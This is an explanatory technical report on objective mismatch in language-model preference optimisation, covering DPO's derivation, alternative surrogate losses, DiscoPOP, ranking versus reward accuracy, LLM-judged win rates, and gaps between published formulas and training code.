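# Objective mismatch between training losses and evaluation metrics in LLM preference optimisation

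## How language models are trained on preferences and scored

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. People, or another model used in their place, pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training then makes answers like the better one more probable. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text and then, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), to imitate good answers.

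Training minimises a loss, which is a formula that turns the model's probabilities into one number. People want useful answers, and researchers report progress with a separate metric, such as how often a judge prefers the new model's answers to an older model's. Improving the loss, the usefulness of the answers or the metric may not improve the other two. The formula in a paper can also differ from the code that produced its results. Any such gap is called objective mismatch.

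In an automated search for new losses, the training loss and the evaluation metric can diverge at many points. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write about a hundred loss functions as code, trained a model with each valid one and looked for the losses whose models scored best. They singled out a blend of two older losses, which they called DiscoPOP. Understanding what happened to DiscoPOP requires some background, starting with a single pair of answers.

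### One preference pair

Suppose a user asks a chatbot why the sky is blue. One answer explains how air scatters sunlight, and another is shorter and vaguer. A rater picks the first. The prompt x, the chosen answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l form a preference pair.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the product of those probabilities along an answer is the probability of the whole answer. So the model amounts to a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, and in that role the literature calls it a policy, π. Beside it sits the reference model, π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training began. Whole-answer probabilities are minute, so everyone works with their logarithms. For the sky question, some way into training, they might look like this (the numbers are invented):

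| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −42 | −38 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −41 | −40 |
| Change | +1 | −2 |

The reference model assigns a higher probability to the vaguer answer. This is fairly common when the rejected answer is shorter, because each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another factor below one.

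The margin ρ is the change for the chosen answer minus the change for the rejected answer, here 1 − (−2) = 3. In symbols:

ρ = log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The margin measures how much more the policy favours the chosen answer than the reference model does. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every margin is zero.

### From a reward to a loss

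Until 2023 the usual way to learn from such pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score r(x, y), to score chosen answers higher than rejected ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce answers with high scores.

The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, relates scores to choices. Under this model, the probability that a rater prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a one-point lead for y_w gives about 0.73.

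A policy trained on the score alone can drift into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and positive otherwise, and β controls how strongly training penalises it.

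Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, needs neither the separate reward model nor the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got there by solving the penalised problem on paper. Put both terms under one average, divide by −β, and the task becomes to minimise the average of

log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) )

The denominator is the reference model reweighted by reward. It does not sum to one over all answers, but dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution. The expression is then a KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, plus a term in Z(x) that the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is smallest when its two distributions coincide, so the best policy is

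π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As a recipe this is useless, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β · log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β · log Z(x), which cancels, and what remains is exactly βρ. The probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is then σ(βρ). Making the observed choices as probable as possible means minimising −log σ(βρ), which is the same as

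log(1 + exp(−βρ))

averaged over the pairs. This is the DPO loss.

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default. At the start of training, ρ is 0 and the loss on any pair is log 2, or 0.693. For the sky question, βρ is 0.3, σ(0.3) is 0.574, and the loss falls to 0.554. The gradient is weighted by 1 − σ(βρ), so the update is larger when the policy is more wrong about a pair. The weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.426 at ρ = 3, and would be 0.574 at ρ = −3. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight, and some of the resulting summaries just repeated the word "when".

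In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) derived the margin that perfect optimisation would produce. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the ideal margin is log(α/(1 − α)) divided by β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the margin is 4.05, just enough to overcome the reference model's lead of 4 for the vaguer answer. With β = 0.5, it is only 0.81, and the vaguer answer stays ahead, because a large β holds the policy close to the reference model. If the choice is recorded as certain in the data (α = 1), the ideal margin is infinite.

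The derivation also relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that one score per answer explains all the choices. If raters prefer answer A to B three times out of four, and B to C three times out of four, the assumption implies that they prefer A to C nine times out of ten. If they do so only three times out of four, no set of scores fits all three rates, even though the order is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a larger model cannot remove this error, because it comes from writing preferences as differences of scores.

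### Other losses of the same shape

The last step of the derivation can use functions other than the logarithm of a sigmoid. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats fitting a reward to pairs as ordinary classification, where the sign of the reward difference is the predicted winner. Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the share of wrong predictions, because that share changes in jumps and is flat in between. Statisticians have long minimised a better-behaved function instead, called a surrogate loss. Applying any such function f to βρ gives a loss for preference training. The table gives four examples, with their values at a few points.

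| Loss | f(βρ) | βρ = −1 | βρ = 0 | βρ = 0.3 | βρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Squared (IPO, Identity Preference Optimization) | (βρ − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Hinge (SLiC, Sequence Likelihood Calibration) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Exponential | exp(−βρ) | 2.72 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

Comparing the values within a column means little, because training depends on the slope of each loss function. All four losses slope downward at zero, so they all start by raising the margin. Past βρ = 1, the squared loss rises again, so training lowers the margin, while the hinge loss is flat and has no further effect. The logistic and exponential losses keep raising the margin, but their slopes flatten as it grows. DiscoPOP mixes the logistic and exponential losses in proportions that vary with the margin.

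The effect of β depends on the choice of f. Near the start of training, only the slope and curvature of f at zero matter, and Tang and colleagues show that β times the ratio of curvature to slope determines how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. The ratio is 1 for the squared loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss, so DPO needs about twice the β for the same strength of regularisation. In their summarisation experiments, the squared loss did best around β = 1 and most of the others around β = 10, but the best results were similar, and choosing β well appeared to matter more than choosing f. Comparing two losses at the same β therefore partly compares two strengths of regularisation. Lu and colleagues' search made this kind of comparison, since it varied the loss while keeping the training settings fixed.

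A loss name in the table can refer to different formulas in different sources. Tang and colleagues write IPO as (βρ − 1)², which is smallest at a margin of ρ = 1/β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives (βρ − 1/2)², which is smallest at half that margin. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, gives (ρ − 1/(2β))², which has the same minimum as the survey's version but is larger by a factor of 1/β². With β = 0.1, Tang and colleagues' version pushes the margin towards 10 and the other two push it towards 5. Lambert's gradients are a hundred times as large as the survey's, though many optimisers rescale gradients and so remove much of this difference.

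*SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a loss that differs more from the hinge loss in the table. Its margin has no reference model, and a second term rewards imitating good answers. The first term is max(0, δ − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x)), with δ = 1 in the paper's experiments. For the sky question, this term equals 1 + 41 − 40 = 2. It reaches zero only when the policy makes the chosen answer about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the hinge loss in the table reaches zero at ρ = 10, regardless of which answer is then more probable.

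### How researchers score the trained model

One way to score a policy is by ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which it gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. The sky question counts as a failure because the chosen answer's log-probability, −41, is below the rejected answer's, −40. The policy has moved in the right direction, but not far enough to rank the chosen answer first.

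Ranking accuracy is easy to confuse with reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The sky question counts as a success under reward accuracy. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, lists reward accuracy among the figures the software logs during training. Chen and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy matters more in practice, because users receive answers drawn from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. The difference between the two measures is large. Zephyr 7B DPO, an open model trained with this loss, ranked only 42% of the pairs in one validation set correctly, or 54% after a correction for answer length.

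Of the two, the DPO loss tracks reward accuracy. Wills and colleagues call it contextual preference accuracy and show that it falls short of the best attainable value by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. This bound is loose, since an average loss only 0.02 above the minimum still allows a shortfall of 20 percentage points. They don't offer this accuracy as a measure of answer quality, because both answers in a pair can lose probability while the margin grows.

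The other way to score a model is to have it write answers and measure its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a fixed opponent's. Human judges are slow and expensive, so from 2023 researchers mostly used GPT-4. A win rate means little unless the opponent is named. Lu and colleagues' DPO model won 11.23% of comparisons against GPT-4 and 78.72% against the SFT model it had started from. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO and RLHF models, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 47% of the time under a simple prompt and 54% under a prompt that also asked for concision. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time.

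Two benchmarks turned this kind of judging into a standard test, and both figure in the DiscoPOP work:

- **MT-Bench** is a set of open-ended questions with follow-up turns, in eight categories that run from writing and roleplay to mathematics and coding. GPT-4 grades the answers, and the model's score is an average out of 10. Lu and colleagues used it as the search score, the number by which their search compared candidate losses. Their DPO model scored 7.888 and the best discovered loss 7.978.
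- **AlpacaEval 2.0** consists of single-turn prompts and reports a win rate, again with GPT-4 as judge. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, it also has a length-controlled form, which estimates the win rate that would remain if the two answers were equally long. For the DPO model above, length control cut the 78.72% against the SFT model to 63.34%, which suggests that training had made the answers longer as well as better. Against GPT-4 it raised the figure slightly, to 12.81%.

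Lu and colleagues chose these tests partly because their results agreed well with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. For length-controlled AlpacaEval, the reported correlation was 0.98.

Both benchmarks, from 2023 and 2024, are now outdated, and current models are far more capable than the judge. In 2026 developers compare leading models mainly on long tasks with checkable results, such as a working change to a software project. Language models still judge open-ended answers, but the judges are newer. DPO's role has also changed. Lambert finds it in the recipes of open models from late 2025, including Olmo 3, and regards it as a way to train a solid model but not the best one.

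### From what people want to the code that runs

Preference optimisation involves translating a human goal into a metric, the metric into a training loss, the loss into a printed formula, and the formula into code. Each step can fail separately. The metric can fail to reflect the goal, as when Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given their simple prompt, chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Reducing the loss can also fail to improve the metric. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human comparisons, the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer and never settled at a stable length.

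A formula may not fully specify the loss that someone minimised, because it can omit the value of β or a constant that the experiment depended on. Code can also depart from the formula. DPO takes about four lines of code: subtract the rejected log-probability from the chosen one for each model, subtract the reference model's result from the policy's, multiply by β, and apply the negative log-sigmoid. These steps don't specify whether an answer's log-probability is the sum over its tokens, as in the derivation, or the average. For a hundred-token answer, the sum is a hundred times the average. Hugging Face offers the averaged version as a separate option. Choosing the wrong version raises no error, and training still lowers the loss and produces a model.

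## What counts as an objective mismatch

Two objectives are mismatched when someone treats them as interchangeable and they are not. In preference optimisation, this can happen between a loss and a metric, between two versions of a loss, or between a formula and the code that implements it. Evidence of one kind of mismatch is little evidence of the others, so each kind needs its own definition.

A surrogate loss mismatches an evaluation metric if training could produce two policies where the one with the lower loss scores worse on the metric. Suppose there are two preference pairs and β = 0.1. On the hard pair, the reference model puts the rejected answer ahead by 4 in log-probability, as in the sky question. On the easy pair, it puts the chosen answer ahead by 1. Relative to the reference model, policy A has margins of 5 on the hard pair and 0 on the easy one, so it ranks both correctly.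 Policy B has margins of 3 and 12, so it still ranks the hard pair wrongly and has half of A's ranking accuracy. Yet the average DPO loss is 0.584 for A and 0.409 for B, because B's larger margin on the easy pair lowers the average by more than its smaller margin on the hard pair raises it.

An objective mismatch occurs when the final evaluation uses a different loss from the one a search found, but the result is presented as evidence for the loss the search found. Suppose a search picks the hinge loss max(0, 1 − ρ/10), where ρ is the margin, and a colleague tidying the code for the final benchmark drops the division by 10. The original loss stops raising a margin once it reaches 10, while the edited loss stops at 1, so even an excellent benchmark score would be a result for a different loss from the one the search picked.

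A published formula mismatches the code if a reader who implemented it at the paper's settings would minimise a different objective from the one the code minimised. For example, *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023), a paper about objective mismatch, prints the loss for a reward model as log(1 + exp(r_chosen − r_rejected)). Minimising this would teach the reward model to score rejected answers higher. Working code swaps the two rewards, as does the formula in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which Lambert co-authored. The slip affected no results because *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper without experiments.

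Other cases are more serious. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and code from GitHub issues and reproducibility reports, and 24% of them concerned the loss. In 55% of the 92, the code did something different from what the paper described. In the rest, the code either had an important component that the paper left out or lacked a step that the paper included.

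### From robot control to chatbots

The term comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then uses that model to plan. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the model is trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, while the planner searches for actions with high reward. They defined objective mismatch as optimising one objective in the hope that a second, often uncorrelated, metric will improve too.

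Lambert and colleagues took a predictive model for balancing a pole on a moving cart and searched for changes to only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood of the validation data rose slightly. Giving more weight to training data near the best trajectory helped on small datasets, but it requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead trained the predictive model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on expected reward.

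Lambert and Calandra carried the term over to RLHF, where no environment supplies a true reward to fall back on. They described three links between parts that developers handle separately:

- **Reward model and policy training.** The policy may exploit errors in the reward model instead of learning what it captures. They expected the most progress here, since the problem is largely one of engineering.
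- **Reward model and evaluation.** Reward models typically agree with 60–75% of held-out human choices, and those choices may not match what the eventual users want.
- **Policy training and evaluation.** Developers commonly take a rising reward score as a sign that the model is getting better.

The last link assumes that the reward model's score for the current policy correlates with downstream evaluation, and they called this assumption unproven. Yet they also thought this link contributed least to the mismatch. The two claims are consistent if a failure of this correlation is mainly a symptom of problems in the reward model or its data.

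Researchers have since more often studied a related question, whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. The answer depends on how the reward model is used. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the picks. They then used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some top-scoring ones did badly when they came from a different starting model than the policy.

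*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker relation. It trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, and the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain from training with it stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A separate reward model served as the ground truth for both measurements, so disagreement between labellers and judges cannot explain the result. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

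DPO removes the link between reward model and policy because one network serves as both. The problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain, as Lambert and Calandra noted. Chen and colleagues directly tested the link between ranking accuracy and win rate by following a model with 2.8 billion parameters through DPO training. The two measures rose together only while the model stayed close to the reference model. Later, the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

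Other papers use the term more broadly. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) applies it to pre-training, which teaches a model the statistics of text, whereas users want help with their own goals. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) applies it to simulated people in robot training, where the most realistic simulation may not give the robot the most useful practice. All these uses compare a training objective with a goal. Extending the term to two versions of one loss requires a rule for when the versions count as the same.

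### A test of sameness

Two losses f and g are the same objective over a range of settings if, at every setting in that range,

g(ρ) = a · f(ρ) + c, with a > 0, for every margin ρ.

The numbers a and c may change with β, but not from one preference pair to another. If the condition holds, the losses averaged over a dataset have the same relation, so they rank all policies identically and are minimised by the same policies. Their gradients differ only by the factor a. For losses that take more than the margin as input, the condition must hold for every value of those inputs.

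If one loss is an increasing function of another, but not a multiple of it plus a constant, the two agree on whether a single pair has improved but can disagree on the average over many pairs. The exponential loss, for example, is an increasing function of the logistic loss, since exp(−βρ) equals exp(logistic loss) − 1. If a change to the policy moves two pairs from βρ = 0 to −1 and 3, the average logistic loss falls from 0.693 to 0.681, while the average exponential loss rises from 1 to 1.38. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) makes the same point about win rates. An increasing function inside the average changes which differences count most, and in general changes the best policy, though not if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

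The test can be applied to the three versions of IPO in the previous section. Lambert's version is a positive multiple of the survey's at every β, so the two are the same objective. Tang and colleagues' version fails the test against both at the same β, but it equals four times the survey's version at half the β. A run at β = 0.2 with Tang and colleagues' version therefore matches a run at β = 0.1 with the survey's. Copying β from one paper to another without checking the formula can change the objective.

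Some pairs of losses agree at only one value of β. Suppose a paper prints log(1 + exp(−βρ)) and the code computes log(1 + exp(−ρ/10)), with the 10 hard-coded. At β = 0.1 the two are identical, and either describes the experiment correctly. Changing β to 0.5 changes the formula but not the code, so the two are the same objective only if β is fixed at 0.1. DiscoPOP's published formula and searched code likewise agree only at β = 0.05.

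Conversely, one formula can give different objectives at different values of β. With β = 0.5, the DPO loss is five times as steep as with β = 0.1 at a margin of 0, but only about an eighth as steep at a margin of 10. Because this ratio changes with the margin, neither loss is a constant multiple of the other. Changing β would only rescale the loss if the loss were a straight line, as the hinge loss is while every margin stays below its kink.

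Averaging log-probabilities per token gives the same objective as summing them over the answer only if all answers have equal length and β is rescaled to match. With unequal lengths, even the sign of the margin can change. For example, if a chosen answer of 10 tokens loses 4 in log-probability and a rejected answer of 50 tokens loses 5, the summed margin is +1 but the averaged margin is −0.3.

Two training runs can produce different models even if their losses pass the test. Multiplying a loss by a larger constant acts like raising the learning rate in plain gradient descent. If the training code adds a second term, such as the imitation term in SLiC-HF, the multiplication also changes the balance between the two terms, so the test has to cover the whole quantity that the code minimises.

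### Problems that resemble a mismatch

A model overfits when it improves on its training data but gets worse on new data by the same measure. Researchers can check for this by computing the training loss on held-out pairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the test loss was still falling after the win rate had started to fall, so ordinary overfitting does not explain the decline.

Distribution shift is a change in the data while the measure stays the same. In practice it is hard to separate from objective mismatch, and Lambert and Calandra include in their account of mismatch the gap between the people who supply preference data and the people who use the model. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) is a borderline case. It used automated search to tune a loss on MuJoCo, a simulator for robot movement, and then applied that loss to language models. If the loss is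 unchanged, the search and the evaluation use the same loss. The search score may still be a poor predictor of language model performance, because it was measured on a different task.

Reward over-optimisation happens during training, when the proxy keeps improving while what it stands for first improves and then declines. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, connects it to Goodhart's law, usually given as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Objective mismatch, by contrast, exists before training starts and may never show up in a short enough run.

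Over-optimisation can also overlap with overfitting. Lambert reproduces a 2022 experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each part. A policy trained against one reward model kept scoring higher on it, but after about 150,000 samples its score on the other stopped improving. The policy over-optimised a proxy, but the reward model's failure looks more like overfitting, since the two reward models had the same task and differed only in which comparisons they were trained on.

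A bug is code that fails to do what its author intended. Baumgärtner and Gurevych leave bugs out of their dataset because bugs have nothing to do with the paper's description. That suits a study of how papers describe methods, but it is too narrow for finding out which objective produced a result. This report therefore counts a bug as a mismatch if it changes the objective, as a reversed sign in the loss does, but not if it only garbles the training log. Baumgärtner and Gurevych also exclude trivial details, such as a tiny number added to a denominator to avoid division by zero. Such a number can fail the sameness test, which is exact, but calling it a mismatch would serve no purpose.

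Hyperparameters also differ in whether they change the objective. The learning rate and batch size affect the trained model but not the objective. β is part of the loss, so changing it changes the objective. Any choice of β is fine if the paper reports it, but using a result obtained at one β as evidence for the loss at another is a mismatch. For Baumgärtner and Gurevych, a wrong default value in the code doesn't count if users can set the paper's value themselves, but when a loss is evaluated, whether there is a mismatch depends on the value used in the run.

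### Deliberate mismatch

Every surrogate loss differs from its metric by design, so the difference alone is not grounds for criticism. A win rate depends on sampled answers, and sampling is not differentiable, so ordinary gradient descent cannot optimise the win rate directly. Some goals are hard to specify at all; Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply.

Reinforcement learning gets round the sampling problem by raising the probability of sampled answers that scored well. Zhang and Ranganath describe a family of methods that use this approach to optimise win rate directly. They prove that any improvement in these methods' objectives is an improvement in a form of win rate, which is not true of DPO. In their experiments, however, the methods did worse than the theory suggested because they were hard to optimise. Training on a surrogate that is easier to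 minimise may therefore give a better model, even if the surrogate matches win rate less closely.

An inaccurate objective can speed up learning. In a small simulation, Shang and colleagues gave the best answer a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on the true rewards settled on it for a long time. When they falsely lowered the mediocre answer's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer.

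## Why a lower preference loss can produce worse answers

A preference loss compares two answers at a time, but a user receives one answer out of everything the model might write. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and every rater prefers A to B and B to C. The training data contain only the pair (A, B), and β is 0.1. The table gives the probability of each answer under the reference model and under two policies that have the same loss.

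| | A | B | C | DPO loss on (A, B) | Win rate against the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Policy P | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.585 | 0.17 |
| Policy Q | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.585 | 0.68 |

Policy P makes A ten times as probable as B. The reference model gives A and B equal probability, so the margin is log 10, or 2.30. Scaled by 0.1, this lowers the loss from log 2, or 0.693, to log(1 + exp(−0.23)), or 0.585. But P answers C 89% of the time. Counting a tie as half a win, A scores 0.8 against the reference model, B 0.4 and C 0.1. P's win rate is therefore 0.10 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.89 × 0.1, or about 17%. Policy Q has the same ratio of A to B, and so the same loss (up to rounding), but its win rate is 68%.

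The loss on this pair depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's and doesn't limit C's probability. Adding the pairs (A, C) and (B, C) would show that P is worse than the reference model, with an average loss over all three pairs of 0.81 compared with 0.69. With real text, though, the possible answers to a prompt far outnumber the pairs anyone could label.

The example shows what the loss permits, which may differ from what training produces. If a model had a separate score for each answer, gradient descent on (A, B) would raise A's score, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged, which produces Q. But a language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so changing one answer's score also changes others, and training can end up nearer to P.

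### What a score has to respect

Zhang and Ranganath ask which ways of scoring a model follow from preference data alone, and they impose two conditions. Preference-consistency requires that, when there is one prompt and the model always gives one answer and its opponent always gives another, the score rises with the probability that raters prefer the model's answer. Prevalence-consistency requires the score to weight each case by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 30% of the time and like model 2 the rest of the time, its score must be 0.3 times the score of model 1 plus 0.7 times the score of model 2. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

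Any model is a mixture of single answers, so under these conditions its score must be an average of h(probability that raters prefer the model's answer), where h is some increasing function. The average is taken over prompts and over the answers from both sides of the comparison. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. If h is the log-odds and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the score is the average reward plus a constant. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that win rate, in this broad sense, is the only evaluation that can matter. This seems right about what pairwise data can support by themselves, but it goes too far for a developer who cares most about the worst answers, such as those to dangerous requests, and who has good reason not to settle for an average.

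The DPO loss violates both conditions. It averages over pairs fixed before training, so A and B keep their full weight even after the policy almost never generates either. Drawing the pairs from the reference model would raise policy P's loss, because C would appear in them often enough, but this would not help if the reference model almost never generated C.

Drawing fresh answers from the current policy throughout training is not enough either. The quantity inside the average is the logarithm of σ(βρ), the preference probability implied by the policy, and this is not a fixed function of what the raters prefer. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with β = 1 in which raters choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 93%. The starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33 then has a lower loss than one with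 0.56, 0.43 and 0.01 (0.59 against 0.64). The RLHF objective rewards a high win rate against the starting model and a small KL divergence from it, and the policy with the lower loss is slightly worse on both.

The same setting allows larger reversals. Leaving A at 0.1 and moving some probability from C to B (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) gives a lower loss than moving most of the probability to A (0.8, 0.001, 0.199), but also a lower win rate. These probabilities give losses of 0.69 and 0.86 and win rates of 51% and 78%, respectively. The paper reports different values (losses of 0.51 and 0.78, win rates of 54% and 67%), but in the same order.

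Zhang and Ranganath say that an objective has win-rate correspondence if improving the objective always improves the win rate. They distinguish this from win-rate consistency, which concerns only the best policy under the objective. DPO has a regularised form of consistency because its derivation starts from the best policy for RLHF. But it lacks correspondence, so a falling loss is an unreliable sign of progress towards that policy.

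The simplest use of preference data is to train a model to imitate the preferred answers. This method has neither property, but its outcome is easy to predict. If both answers in each pair come from the starting model, a model that imitates the winners perfectly has a win rate against the starting model of 0.5 plus twice the variance of the answers' scores against it. In the opening example, the scores are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 and the variance is 0.072, so imitation reaches a win rate of 64%. More data would not raise this to 80%, the win rate of a model that always answers A.

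To test how much these properties matter in practice, Zhang and Ranganath trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on two public datasets. The same judge model relabelled the pairs and scored the outputs, so disagreement between raters and evaluator could not affect the results. Imitation and strongly regularised DPO performed about as well as their theoretical optima predicted. Weakly regularised DPO performed worse than predicted, and RLHF performed much worse, despite having better theoretical properties. RLHF's results worsened when it used the judge directly instead of a learned reward model.

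They also tried 72 versions of direct win-rate training, varying h, β, the dataset and the estimate of the raters' preferences. Win rates ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of h was consistently best. In 19 of the 72 runs, the trained model lost to the model it started from more often than it won. Across these runs, lower training loss correlated with a higher win rate, much more clearly than any of the design choices did. This correlation was found for objectives built from win rate, so it cannot be assumed to hold for DPO. For DPO, they recommend choosing checkpoints by a measure other than the loss, such as win rate.

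### Pairs that the reference model gets wrong

Even on the labelled pairs, a low loss may leave the wrong answer more probable. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability that is higher by L, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the margin exceeds L, which requires a DPO loss on that pair below log(1 + exp(−βL)). For the sky question, with L = 4 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.513, so the loss of 0.554 was still too high. For L = 47, the threshold is 0.009.

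Chen and colleagues (2024) pointed out that DPO seldom corrects the order when the reference model favours the rejected answer. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, attribute this to premature satisfaction. The weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In their example, β is 1 and the reference model favours the rejected answer by 3. When the policy has reduced that lead to 1, the weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the policy still favours the rejected answer.

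At the more usual β = 0.1, the same case gives a weight of 0.45, so little signal is lost. The problem at that setting comes from large leads, which are common. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, measured the difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers under Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a standard deviation of 47. With a lead that large, the weight is only 0.009 when the policy gives both answers equal probability.

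A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3-8B on the UltraFeedback dataset. Even the version already aligned with SimPO, a loss that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities per token, favoured the rejected answer in about 45% of pairs. Their remedy, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral whenever it favours the rejected answer. With the same starting model and settings, HyPO training led to 60.4% of evaluation pairs being ranked correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and HyPO's answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons.

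The paper reports an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO with a version that also uses a SimPO-aligned reference model and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. In the ablation on Llama-3 models, this full method beat DPO by 8.9 percentage points on average, and without the two additions it did so by 4.7 points. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that if a label is wrong and the reference model ranked the two answers correctly, HyPO trains the model more strongly towards the worse answer than DPO does.

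### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from these pairs. Their theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if RLHF's best policy favours the preferred answer on every pair in the data. That policy adds Δr/β to the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers, where Δr is the difference in their rewards. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by at least Δr/β, RLHF's best policy does not favour the preferred answer.

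The algebra of the DPO loss does not support the "if and only if". If the data contain the raters' verdicts in their true proportions, the loss on a pair is lowest at the ideal margin given earlier, log(α/(1 − α))/β. Under the Bradley–Terry model this equals Δr/β, as in RLHF, whichever answer the reference model favours. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same optimum even on a pair that fails the condition, such as the sky question with 60% agreement and β = 0.5, where the vaguer answer remains more probable at that optimum.

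DPO and RLHF differ when the data record each pair only once, with one winner. DPO's ideal margin is then infinite, while RLHF with finite rewards has a finite one. Yang and colleagues use this difference in their argument, but it occurs whether or not their condition holds. In *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment*, Tan (2025) treats the same difference as a general flaw in DPO.

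The condition is still useful for checking whether the policy that RLHF aims at would rank the labelled pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues found that it would misrank 45.5% of pairs at β = 0.1, but this figure depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. Their average correction was only 0.20, which implies a reward difference of about 0.02 and raters split 50.5 to 49.5. That split is implausible for pairs with a clear winner, so the reward scores are probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If the typical difference were 2, meaning 88% agreement, the correction would be 20 and the share of misranked pairs would drop to roughly 30%, assuming a bell-shaped spread of leads.

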